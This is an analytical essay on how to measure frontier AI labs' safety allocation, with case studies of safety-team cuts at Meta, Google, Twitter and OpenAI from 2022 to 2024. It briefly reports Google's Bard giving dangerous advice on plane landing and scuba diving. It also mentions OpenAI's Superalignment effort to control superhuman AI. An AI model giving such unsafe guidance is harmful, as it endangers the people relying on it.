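Publications are the only measure that outsiders can collect themselves for several labs and many past years. Lennart Finke gathered the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 on Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve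 to the share of each company's publications classed as safety work over time.

Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke called Anthropic's fall the biggest surprise in the data. He offered a benign explanation, that the people who build Anthropic's products had become more vocal. He described the exercise as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. He counted every post equally, whether it took a week or a year.

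Commenters found more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate site for alignment research, which Finke had not searched. If the company moved more of its safety writing there over the years, that alone could produce a downward trend on the main blog. Finke said he would probably have to make a second version. Another objection was that DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its Gemini models, so safety looks like a smaller part of its work than it is.

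The hardest objection to address is that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could use it. The published total is therefore mostly what a lab is willing to give away, and a commenter argued that nobody can work out safety's share of frontier research without private data. Competition also affects how much labs withhold. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers a year, and then a strong rival leads it to withhold 60 of the 80. Safety's share of its publications rises from 20 to 50 percent. A commercial shock can therefore make a lab look more committed to safety just when it is under pressure to cut safety work.

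There are also too few publications to show when a change happened. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year. Detecting a fall in safety's share from 30 to 20 percent with reasonable confidence would require roughly 290 posts from before the leadership change and as many from after it. Publications also lag behind the work, so those from a new leader's first months mostly reflect the previous leader's decisions.

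Growth in a lab's safety publications may partly or wholly reflect a trend across the field. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Silva treats the definition of safety as a design choice and excludes work on the robustness of narrow AI systems.

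Finke thought the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, was a much better version of what he had attempted. For the index, a panel of experts grades several companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The panel assesses all the companies on the same questions at about the same time, and the grades cover conduct that a budget wouldn't show, such as whether a company has published a plan for dangerous capabilities. But the grades don't measure the share of a company's resources that goes to safety. A company can improve its grade by disclosing work it was already doing, and the institute has revised its indicators between editions. The experts also follow the news, and if they mark a lab down because its leaders have just fallen out in public, the leadership change has affected the grade directly, whether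 or not the safety budget changed. The index is better used to check whether a lab's practices changed in the same direction as its spending.

### When teams merge

Reorganizations are probably the most troublesome source of error, because new leaders often reorganize. Suppose the new head of the lab with 60 safety staff out of 1,000 merges them with 140 engineers who work on product reliability. If the lab calls the new group "safety and reliability" and counts everyone in it, the safety share rises from 6 to 20 percent. If it calls the group "research" and stops reporting safety separately, the share appears to be zero. In either case, all 200 people may be doing the same work as before. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams in 2026 poses this problem for anyone counting its safety staff.

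Relabelling of this kind happens when the leaders change, which is when the researcher is looking for an effect. It can raise or lower the measured safety allocation, and it doesn't average out like ordinary noise. Researchers can avoid the problem by classifying people or projects by what they do rather than by team name. Where only team totals exist, a lab could report figures under both the old and new definitions for a few months to show how much of the jump came from the new label.

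A merger can also gradually change the work itself. The 60 safety researchers now share a manager with 140 product engineers, and over the next year that manager may ask the researchers to fix more product faults. A count by job title would miss this change. Logs of what each project used, like those Dean and Larsen propose, would be more likely to show it.

### How often to take a reading

With only one measurement before a leadership change and one after, researchers can't tell a sudden drop from a decline that had already begun. If the share allocated to safety was 8 percent before and 6 percent after, the new leaders look responsible for a loss of 2 points. Earlier measurements of 12 and 10 percent would show that the share was already falling by 2 points each time.

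Random variation calls for still more readings. If the share was steady before the change, a researcher can compare the average of *n* readings on each side of it. When single readings typically stray from their average by σ points, a fall of *d* points stands out clearly (at twice its standard error) only if

n ≥ 8σ² / d²

With σ at 2 points, detecting a 2-point fall takes 8 readings on each side, and a 1-point fall takes 32. If labs reported every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, 8 readings would take about four months and 32 about fifteen. With yearly reports, detecting the larger fall would take 8 years on each side, and the lab would have been through several more shocks by then. Even the fortnightly figures underestimate the time needed, because the formula assumes that each reading varies independently, but a long training run would lower the share in several consecutive reports.

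Frequent measurements also help separate the effects of events that happen close together. If a price war begins in March and the chief executive leaves in May, yearly figures combine their effects into one change, while fortnightly figures give about four readings between the two events. A drop in April would point to the price war, but a drop in June would be harder to interpret, because the old chief executive may have approved the cut before leaving.

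## 2022 to 2023: the advertising slowdown, the launch of ChatGPT, and reorganizations at Google, Meta and Twitter

Large internet companies faced two commercial shocks in 2022. Advertising growth fell and interest rates rose during the year, and on November 30 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that turned AI into a mass-market product. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Google, Meta and Twitter all reorganized and shrank or broke up teams that worked on the harms of AI. None of them published how much it allocated to safety, so the evidence consists of headcounts, layoffs and dates. The dates are especially useful because the two shocks began months apart and should have had different effects.

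### Less money, then a new competitor

In the June quarter of 2022, Meta's revenue fell for the first time, according to KVIA's *Meta’s stock falls 17% as its quarterly profit is cut in half*. Inflation and fears of a recession had weakened demand for advertising. Revenue in the next quarter was $27.7 billion, 4 percent less than a year earlier, though it would have risen 2 percent without the effect of a strong dollar (Meta, 2022). Costs grew 19 percent, operating income fell 46 percent, and free cash flow (the cash left after investment) dropped from $9.5 billion to $0.2 billion.

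Revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, still grew by 6 percent in that quarter, down from 41 percent a year before. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4 percent during 2022. Higher rates make distant profits worth less to investors today, so companies had a reason to cut projects that wouldn't pay off soon.

ChatGPT threatened Google's advertising business, because a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an ad. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue, as Grant and Metz noted in the New York Times. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

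A company that is short of money has reason to cut costs everywhere, while one facing a new competitor has reason to move people and chips to products that can compete. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 80 of them on safety. If it lays off a fifth of every team, it keeps 64 safety staff out of 800, and safety's share is still 8 percent. If it instead moves 20 of the 80 to a chatbot project, nobody loses a job, but the share falls to 6 percent. Pressure from the advertising slowdown should also ease once revenue recovers. Pressure from ChatGPT could continue long after that, but it can't explain anything that happened before the launch on November 30, 2022.

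The effects of the advertising slowdown and the launch of ChatGPT overlapped, because companies short of money still spent heavily on AI. A month before ChatGPT came out, Meta planned to shrink some teams, keep others the same size and add staff only in its highest priorities. It also expected AI capacity to account for nearly all the growth in its capital spending in 2023. So ChatGPT was not the only reason for the shift toward AI that followed. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, linked the two pressures when he announced layoffs in January 2023. In an email to staff, published as *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, he wrote that "Being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others."

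### Did companies cut ethics teams more than other staff?

Most of the teams that lost people in this period worked on AI ethics or content safety. Ethics teams look for harms such as unfair treatment of a group of users. Twitter's ethics team, for example, had worked on a photo-cropping algorithm that seemed to favor white faces. Content-safety teams deal with misinformation, harassment and similar abuse. Catastrophic-risk researchers study whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether people could lose control of it. A leader can care a lot about one of these subjects and very little about another. Cuts to ethics teams are therefore decent evidence of how companies treat work that earns no revenue, but weak evidence of how a frontier lab would treat research on catastrophic risk.

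Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Cuts to responsible-AI teams numbered only in the dozens, according to *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, Creatori di Futuro's repost of a Financial Times article. The article also covers Microsoft's removal of fewer than 10 ethics roles.

A simple check is to compare the share of each team that was laid off with the share for the whole company. If a company lays off 10 percent of its staff and 10 percent of its ethics team, a shortage of money is enough to explain the team's layoffs. A much larger cut to the ethics team suggests that managers ranked it below other teams, but doesn't show why.

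| Team and date | Change in the team | Change in the company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | dissolved (about 20 people) | up 28 percent over the year |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, November 2022 | all but one person laid off | down about half |
| Twitter, trust and safety, November 2022 | down 15 percent | down about half |
| Google, responsible AI, January 2023 | three people laid off | down about 6 percent |
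| Google, unit on misinformation and toxicity, February 2023 | down about a third | down about 6 percent |
| Meta, Responsible AI, from its peak to October 2023 | from nearly 40 people to about 25 | down 24 percent |

Raw Story's *Fact checking on social media is becoming a thing of the past*, which quotes a CNBC article, reports that Twitter lost all but one member of its ethics team but only 15 percent of its trust and safety department. Content safety lost a much smaller share of its staff than the company as a whole. One likely reason is that advertisers don't want their ads next to abuse, so content safety protects revenue in a way that research on biased algorithms does not.

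The loss of Twitter's ethics team may have been an ordinary part of the layoffs, because managers often remove whole teams. When Meta laid off 13 percent of its staff in November 2022, it eliminated a 50-person research team called Probability, VentureBeat reported. That team worked on machine learning infrastructure, not ethics. If Twitter had picked half its staff at random, a team of 10 would have lost nine or more people only about 1 percent of the time. But if it cut half its staff by closing whole teams, any one team had roughly an even chance of being closed.

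Whether Google cut safety staff more deeply than other staff depends on the team. The company cut about 6 percent of its workforce (Haworth, 2023, *Google to cut 12,000 jobs from global workforce*) and let go three members of its responsible AI team the same month (Canadian HR Reporter, *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*). Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics staff (Digital Trends). If the responsible AI team had more than 50 members by 2023, those three people were less than 6 percent of it, a smaller share than the company lost overall. A month later, the unit that worked on misinformation and toxicity lost about a third of its people, more than five times the company-wide rate.

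Meta's Responsible AI team had 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40, and was down to about 25 by October 2023, according to Insider figures repeated in Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*. A fall from 40 to 25 is 38 percent, while Meta's total headcount fell 24 percent, from 87,314 to 66,185, in the year to September 2023 (Meta, 2023). A proportionate cut would have left the team with 30 people, only five more than it had. If every employee had had the same 24 percent chance of leaving, a team of 40 would have shrunk to 25 or fewer about 4 percent of the time. For a team of 38, which is also "nearly 40", the figure is about 11 percent. These figures suggest a disproportionate cut but don't establish one, and the team may have peaked before the year that the company figures cover.

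Total headcount may also be too lenient a standard for judging the loss of 15 people from Meta's Responsible AI team, because Meta evidently spared research more than marketing. Between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, its marketing and sales costs fell by 24 percent, while its research and development costs rose by about 1 percent. The number of researchers may still have fallen, because research and development costs include computing and higher pay.

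### Twitter: cuts before ChatGPT

Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022 and began mass layoffs a week later. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members of the ethics team who had lost their jobs, including the team's former leader, Rumman Chowdhury. The layoffs began almost four weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so a race to build chatbots can't have been the reason for them.

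The takeover gave control of Twitter to Musk, who was already one of the best-known people to warn about AI. In 2014 he called it probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In 2023 he joined calls to pause the development of powerful systems while raising money for his own AI startup, as SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) noted. If worry about AI catastrophe led owners to protect every kind of work on AI's harms, Twitter's ethics team should have been fairly safe.

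A shortage of money could also explain the layoffs, but the takeover caused part of that shortage. Musk financed the purchase partly with about $13 billion of loans that Twitter itself had to repay. This debt is a mediator, so it counts as part of what the new owner did. But Twitter would have faced the advertising slowdown under the old management too. Separating the two effects would require estimating how many people the old management would have laid off and whether the ethics team would have been among them.

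Twitter's debt does not explain why Musk kept 85 percent of the trust and safety staff but almost none of the ethics team, because the debt was the same for both. The difference must come from how the new management valued each team's work, or from practical constraints such as legal duties to remove content. The case shows at most that a leader can fear AI catastrophe and still cut research on fairness and transparency. Twitter did not train frontier models and had no team working on catastrophic risk, so Musk's decisions there are weak evidence of whether he would have protected one.

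### Meta: a team broken up after revenue recovered

Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout this period as its founder, chief executive and majority holder of votes, but authority below him shifted. In 2022 Andrew Bosworth replaced Mike Schroepfer as chief technology officer and took over AI, and Jerome Pesenti, the vice president in charge of AI, left. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes a reorganization that year that placed the Responsible AI team under a group concerned with social impact. Pesenti told Insider that the team also began to concentrate on legal compliance that year, under its technical lead, Esteban Arcaute. He said he found the change reasonable.

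So the team had started to lose its original role before ChatGPT launched. Meta also dissolved its separate Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, a year after a vice president had promoted its work (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). That decision came after Meta's first fall in revenue but before the mass layoffs, when its headcount was still close to its peak. The advertising slowdown may have contributed to the decision, but ChatGPT can't have because it hadn't launched yet.

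Zuckerberg then announced the generative AI group in February 2023 and had it report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and train models for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*. In March he announced another 10,000 layoffs and closed 5,000 unfilled positions. In the same announcement he described AI as the company's largest single investment, according to Fortune (2024).

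In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, and Meta said they would keep working to prevent harm in their new roles, according to *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

By then the advertising slowdown was over. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2023 was $34.1 billion, 23 percent higher than a year before, and its net income rose from $4.4 billion to $11.6 billion. It had substantially completed its planned layoffs by the end of September and expected payroll to grow in 2024 as it hired more technical staff. Alphabet had also rebounded, according to Quartz's *Facebook parent Meta posts sharply higher profit in 3Q* (2023).

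These dates rule out a shortage of money as the immediate reason for the breakup. The team also cost little compared with Meta's profit. If each of the 25 people cost $500,000 a year, the team cost $12.5 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of Meta's profit for that one quarter. Meta also kept the people, so it saved little or nothing by breaking up the team.

The slowdown could still have had a delayed effect. Managers might have decided on the breakup during the slowdown and carried it out later, or the team might have lost too many people by October to be worth keeping as a separate unit. Competition from ChatGPT is the more natural explanation, because Meta moved staff toward generative AI instead of laying them off, and the competition had not eased when revenue recovered. But the timing would also fit a plan that Bosworth or Cox had favored for other reasons.

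Zuckerberg had been skeptical of AI risk since at least 2017, when he called people who promote doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Cox, who gained the new AI group, was known for his work on products, not for any position on AI risk. A belief that stayed the same can't explain why Meta built up a Responsible AI team in 2020 and dispersed it in 2023. But it might help explain why Meta responded to ChatGPT as it did, since a more worried chief executive under the same pressure might have kept the team together or enlarged it. Because Zuckerberg was in charge the whole time, testing this would require comparing Meta with a similar company whose leader was more worried.

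It is also unclear how much work stopped. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, only weeks before the breakup, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued to invest in the Responsible AI team, whose subjects it listed as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. A count by team name would fall from 25 people to zero in November, but a count by activity would not fall if Meta's later statement was accurate and the team's staff continued the same work in their new groups. Neither count would measure work on catastrophic risk, which was not among the subjects Meta listed.

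### Google: only the market changed, then the leader did too

In the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, Google was a rare case of a company whose market changed while its chief executive stayed the same. Pichai reorganized the work of many groups in December 2022. Grant and Metz reported that staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop and release AI products until a conference planned for May. The company also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*), so the group of people with influence at the top did change slightly.

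Pichai moved some content-safety staff to product work within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, before the January layoffs. This is better evidence of the effect of commercial pressure than anything from Meta, because Google still had the same CEO and the change came so soon after the launch. It indicates the direction of the effect but not its size, since Google didn't disclose how many people moved or how many later returned.

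In *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, 18 current and former workers said Google was giving less weight to its ethical commitments as it raced to keep up. Staff who tested Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, had found that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. Managers told the ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI tools, according to Digital Trends' summary of the same report. A Google spokesman replied that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. People unhappy with an employer are more likely to talk to reporters, so 18 accounts can't show how common the experience was. But the accounts are consistent with the earlier reassignments, and they describe product launch decisions that a count of ethics staff would miss.

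The larger reorganization came on April 20, 2023, when Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the combined Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as a move to avoid falling behind, and Pichai said it would significantly accelerate progress. According to The Next Web, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reported directly to Pichai.

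Hassabis wrote in a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" required the lab to work faster and simplify its decisions. He also added a vice president of product to his leadership team. The note contains no figures for safety staff or compute. A leader can write such phrases without changing what the lab spends on safety, so they can't show whether safety work gained or lost from the merger.

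The evidence that Hassabis took the risks of AI seriously is firmer. In a January 2023 interview with Time magazine, three months before the merger, he advised against moving fast and breaking things with AI. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which appeared almost six weeks after the merger. He seems unlikely to have changed his mind in those six weeks, particularly since his new job gave him more reason to play down the danger than to stress it.

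Commercial pressure probably did put the former Brain staff under a leader more worried about AI risk than their previous managers. Google merged Brain and DeepMind largely because of competition, and the merger gave Hassabis authority over both groups. But the obvious reasons for choosing him were that he already ran DeepMind and had a strong scientific record, and nothing in Google's announcements suggests that Pichai chose him for his views on risk. DeepMind's own staff kept the same leader. Pichai remained in charge of Google as a whole and kept the final say over its budget.

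A promotion like this would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. If competition lowered the safety allocation just as a more worried leader took over, an analyst who ignored the market could conclude that worried leaders cut safety work. If a shock brought in a less worried leader, the same mistake would exaggerate the effect of beliefs.

In principle the merger allowed a better comparison. Both groups of staff faced more commercial pressure, but DeepMind's staff kept Hassabis as their leader, while Brain's staff got him as a new one. If safety's share had fallen by 3 points among the DeepMind staff and by 2 among the Brain staff, the 1-point difference would estimate the new leader's effect. This is difference-in-differences within a single company, and it assumes that the extra pressure was equal in both groups, which is doubtful. Brain had long been part of Google's own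 research division, whereas DeepMind had been a more separate lab, so the push toward products may have been a bigger change for DeepMind's staff. In that case the calculation would wrongly attribute the effect of unequal pressure to Hassabis.

The comparison would also have needed headcounts for both halves by type of work, from before April 2023 and for some time afterward, but Google didn't publish them. Hassabis ran the combined lab until August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*), but staff from the two halves were soon working on the same projects, so even an insider would have found it harder each year to say which half a safety researcher belonged to.

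## November 2023 to 2024: the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

Competition led Google to put Demis Hassabis in charge of its AI research, but OpenAI's board gave a different kind of reason for dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). OpenAI was not in commercial trouble. Three days earlier, it had stopped taking new ChatGPT subscribers because demand was so high. Of all the leadership changes at frontier labs, Altman's dismissal looks the most like an experiment, because poor commercial results can't have caused both the dismissal and any cut in safety spending.

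But Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Over the next year, OpenAI closed two safety teams and lost many of its safety researchers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5, 2023 | OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged compute to the problem |
| November 14, 2023 | OpenAI paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus because it lacked capacity |
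| November 17, 2023 | The board dismissed Altman |
| November 20, 2023 | Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft |
| November 21–22, 2023 | OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back under a new board |
| March 2024 | An outside investigation ended, and Altman rejoined the board |
| May 14–17, 2024 | The Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team |
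| October 2, 2024 | OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion |
| October 23, 2024 | Miles Brundage announced his resignation and the end of his AGI Readiness team |

### Why the board acted when it did

OpenAI's board could defy investors because it was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the company selling ChatGPT. Its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits humanity. OpenAI uses the term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. The other four directors signed the decision to remove Altman. They were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

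Most of the public evidence about their reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued Altman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The witnesses testified under oath, but about two years or more after the events, and some had fallen out with Altman or still owned part of OpenAI.

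Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar reasons, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Nobody cited revenue or a shortage of money. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down. It found that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

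The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also records his explanation of the timing, which he gave to lawyers in October 2025. For at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but it wasn't feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever couldn't remember who they were or why they left. Will Hurd left in 2023 to run for president, which had nothing to do with the AI market. Reid Hoffman left that year to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and the boom that followed ChatGPT had made such conflicts more likely. The boom therefore only partly explains why the dismissal became feasible.

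The dispute also had commercial roots. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to limit the harm from them, as Fortune (2023) relayed. Part of Sutskever's memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just brought to market, needed to go through the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed releases. He conceded in 2025 that he had known about this only secondhand. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been very concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

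Commercial success can be a confounder, just as failure can. Demand for ChatGPT took chips that researchers could have used and gave the board more launches to disagree about. If OpenAI had not had a popular product in 2023, the directors might have trusted Altman more and the safety researchers might have had more compute, even with the same people in charge.

### Who gained and who lost power

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company, served as interim chief executive during the five days that Altman was away. Neither held the job long enough to change a budget, so for measuring safety allocation, OpenAI effectively had the same chief executive throughout.

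The board changed much more. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Brockman all left it, though Brockman stayed on as president. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI risks at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

Sutskever also lost his influence inside the company. After returning, Altman wrote that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there, according to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*. But people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said Sutskever never returned to work. They denied reports that he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, and said he had no access to its work.

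This counts as a leadership change, because some of the people who shaped OpenAI's priorities lost the power to do so, but it was nearly the opposite of the change the board intended. The directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. A merger would have been a far better test of whether leaders' beliefs matter, because it would have put people with a strong record of worrying about AI risk in control of OpenAI's chips while its market stayed roughly the same.

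Commercial interests played a large part in the outcome. Investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return and a new board, according to Fortune (2023). Even if the directors dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to money, the arrangement that lasted was one that investors and employees could accept. In ordinary companies, commercial pressure may influence a board's choice of leader, but here it also helped determine who sat on the board.

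### The share sale and the threat to join Microsoft

The board dismissed Altman when OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares, according to a May 2026 TechCrunch report, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The deal valued the company at more than $80 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his reinstatement, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

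Murati testified that OpenAI was then "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. By November 20 he said he deeply regretted his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He has since testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had about $4 billion in vested shares at stake, according to Heath (2026) in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but said under oath that he had not been concerned about losing them.

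The dismissal caused this near-collapse, though it looks like a commercial shock. If the safety-minded directors and Sutskever gave up their power in order to keep the staff from leaving, any compute that safety work lost as a result is part of the dismissal's effect. An analyst who controlled for the threat of mass resignation would leave that part out of the estimate.

The share sale was planned before the dismissal, so an analyst can safely control for the large payout employees were expecting, which helps explain why they reacted so strongly. But the dismissal caused the threat to the sale, so that threat is a mediator. A similar board decision at a lab with no pending share sale might have met less resistance, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere.

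The letter is also poor evidence of what employees thought about safety. People who worked on AGI risk signed it too, including Brundage, who was among the first. Obsolete reports that at least one signatory changed their mind once more information came out.

### What OpenAI promised the Superalignment team

The best-known evidence on OpenAI's safety allocation is its July 2023 promise, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

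The wording leaves the size of the promise very uncertain. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The promise could then have meant:

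- 20 units in total, if OpenAI was to spread a fifth of the 100 over four years. That is 1.3 percent of the 1,500 units it would use.
- 80 units, if OpenAI was to set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity in every year. That is 5.3 percent.
- 300 units, if OpenAI was to give a fifth of everything it used. The promise doesn't support this reading, because it covers only compute secured "to date", but people often describe it this way. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, for example, calls it a pledge of 20 percent of the company's compute.

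OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not only to one team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so a low allocation to the team in its first year would not necessarily have broken the promise. OpenAI's decision to close the team after ten months is harder to defend, unless other teams took over the work and the compute.

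All six of Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. If the sources are right, the promise is a bad baseline for measuring the effect of the dismissal. An analyst who took 20 percent as the level before November 2023 and the team's real allocation as the level afterward would find a large drop that mostly never happened.

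### Refusals before and after November

OpenAI set each team's compute budget once a quarter, and researchers could ask for extra compute, known as "flex" compute, in between. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

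When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He said that over the "past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. The timing suggests that he meant the period after the dismissal. Five of Kahn's sources agreed that the problems had grown worse since then, but one said the team had faced them from the beginning.

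Both accounts could be accurate. Managers may have refused many requests in the autumn of 2023 and even more in the spring of 2024, in which case the dismissal explains the deterioration but not the original shortage. The evidence for the deterioration is fairly good, since five people described it independently of Leike's posts. But they spoke after those posts had appeared and just after a team they knew well had closed, so they may have remembered the early months as better than they were.

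Even exact figures would not be enough to tell a lasting drop from an ordinary fluctuation. The team existed for about nineteen weeks before the dismissal and six months after it, so it went through only one or two quarterly budgets in the first period and about two in the second.

Comparing the Superalignment team with other research teams at OpenAI would be more useful, because they faced the same shortage of chips. Suppose managers granted 60 percent of other teams' flex requests before November and 40 percent afterward, while the Superalignment team's rate fell from 40 percent to 10 percent. The shortage would then explain 20 of the team's 30 lost percentage points, and something specific to the team would explain the other 10. Neither Kahn's sources nor Leike gave figures for the other teams.

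### Half the AGI safety staff leave

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which complicates any comparison between the two labs.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one former employee's count, and he was critical of the company. But Goldman's article and an earlier report by Fortune (2024) together name 13 safety researchers who had left, including Kokotajlo, which is close to the 14 his figures imply.

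Fourteen departures out of 30 is far more than ordinary turnover would produce. Even if a quarter of OpenAI's employees had left in those months, a group of 30 would lose 14 or more by chance less than 1 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that people decide independently. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up", but colleagues who see one another leave rarely decide independently. Other parts of the company were also unsettled. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in August, in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, that two senior executives had left and that Brockman was taking time off.

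AGI safety staff fell even more as a share of all staff. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 by the following October. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, the share fell from 3.9 percent to about 0.9 percent. Hiring alone would have lowered it by 2.1 points even if all 30 safety staff had stayed, and the departures alone would have lowered it by 1.8 points if OpenAI had hired nobody. These add up to more than the actual fall of 3 points because the effects overlap. A booming company would have hired a lot of people under almost any leader, so much of the fall would probably have happened without the dismissal.

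The estimate also covers only one kind of safety work. Other employees worked on the safety of current models, and Kokotajlo said that some former members of the Superalignment team were working on similar projects elsewhere in the company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In May, OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee to advise on critical decisions.

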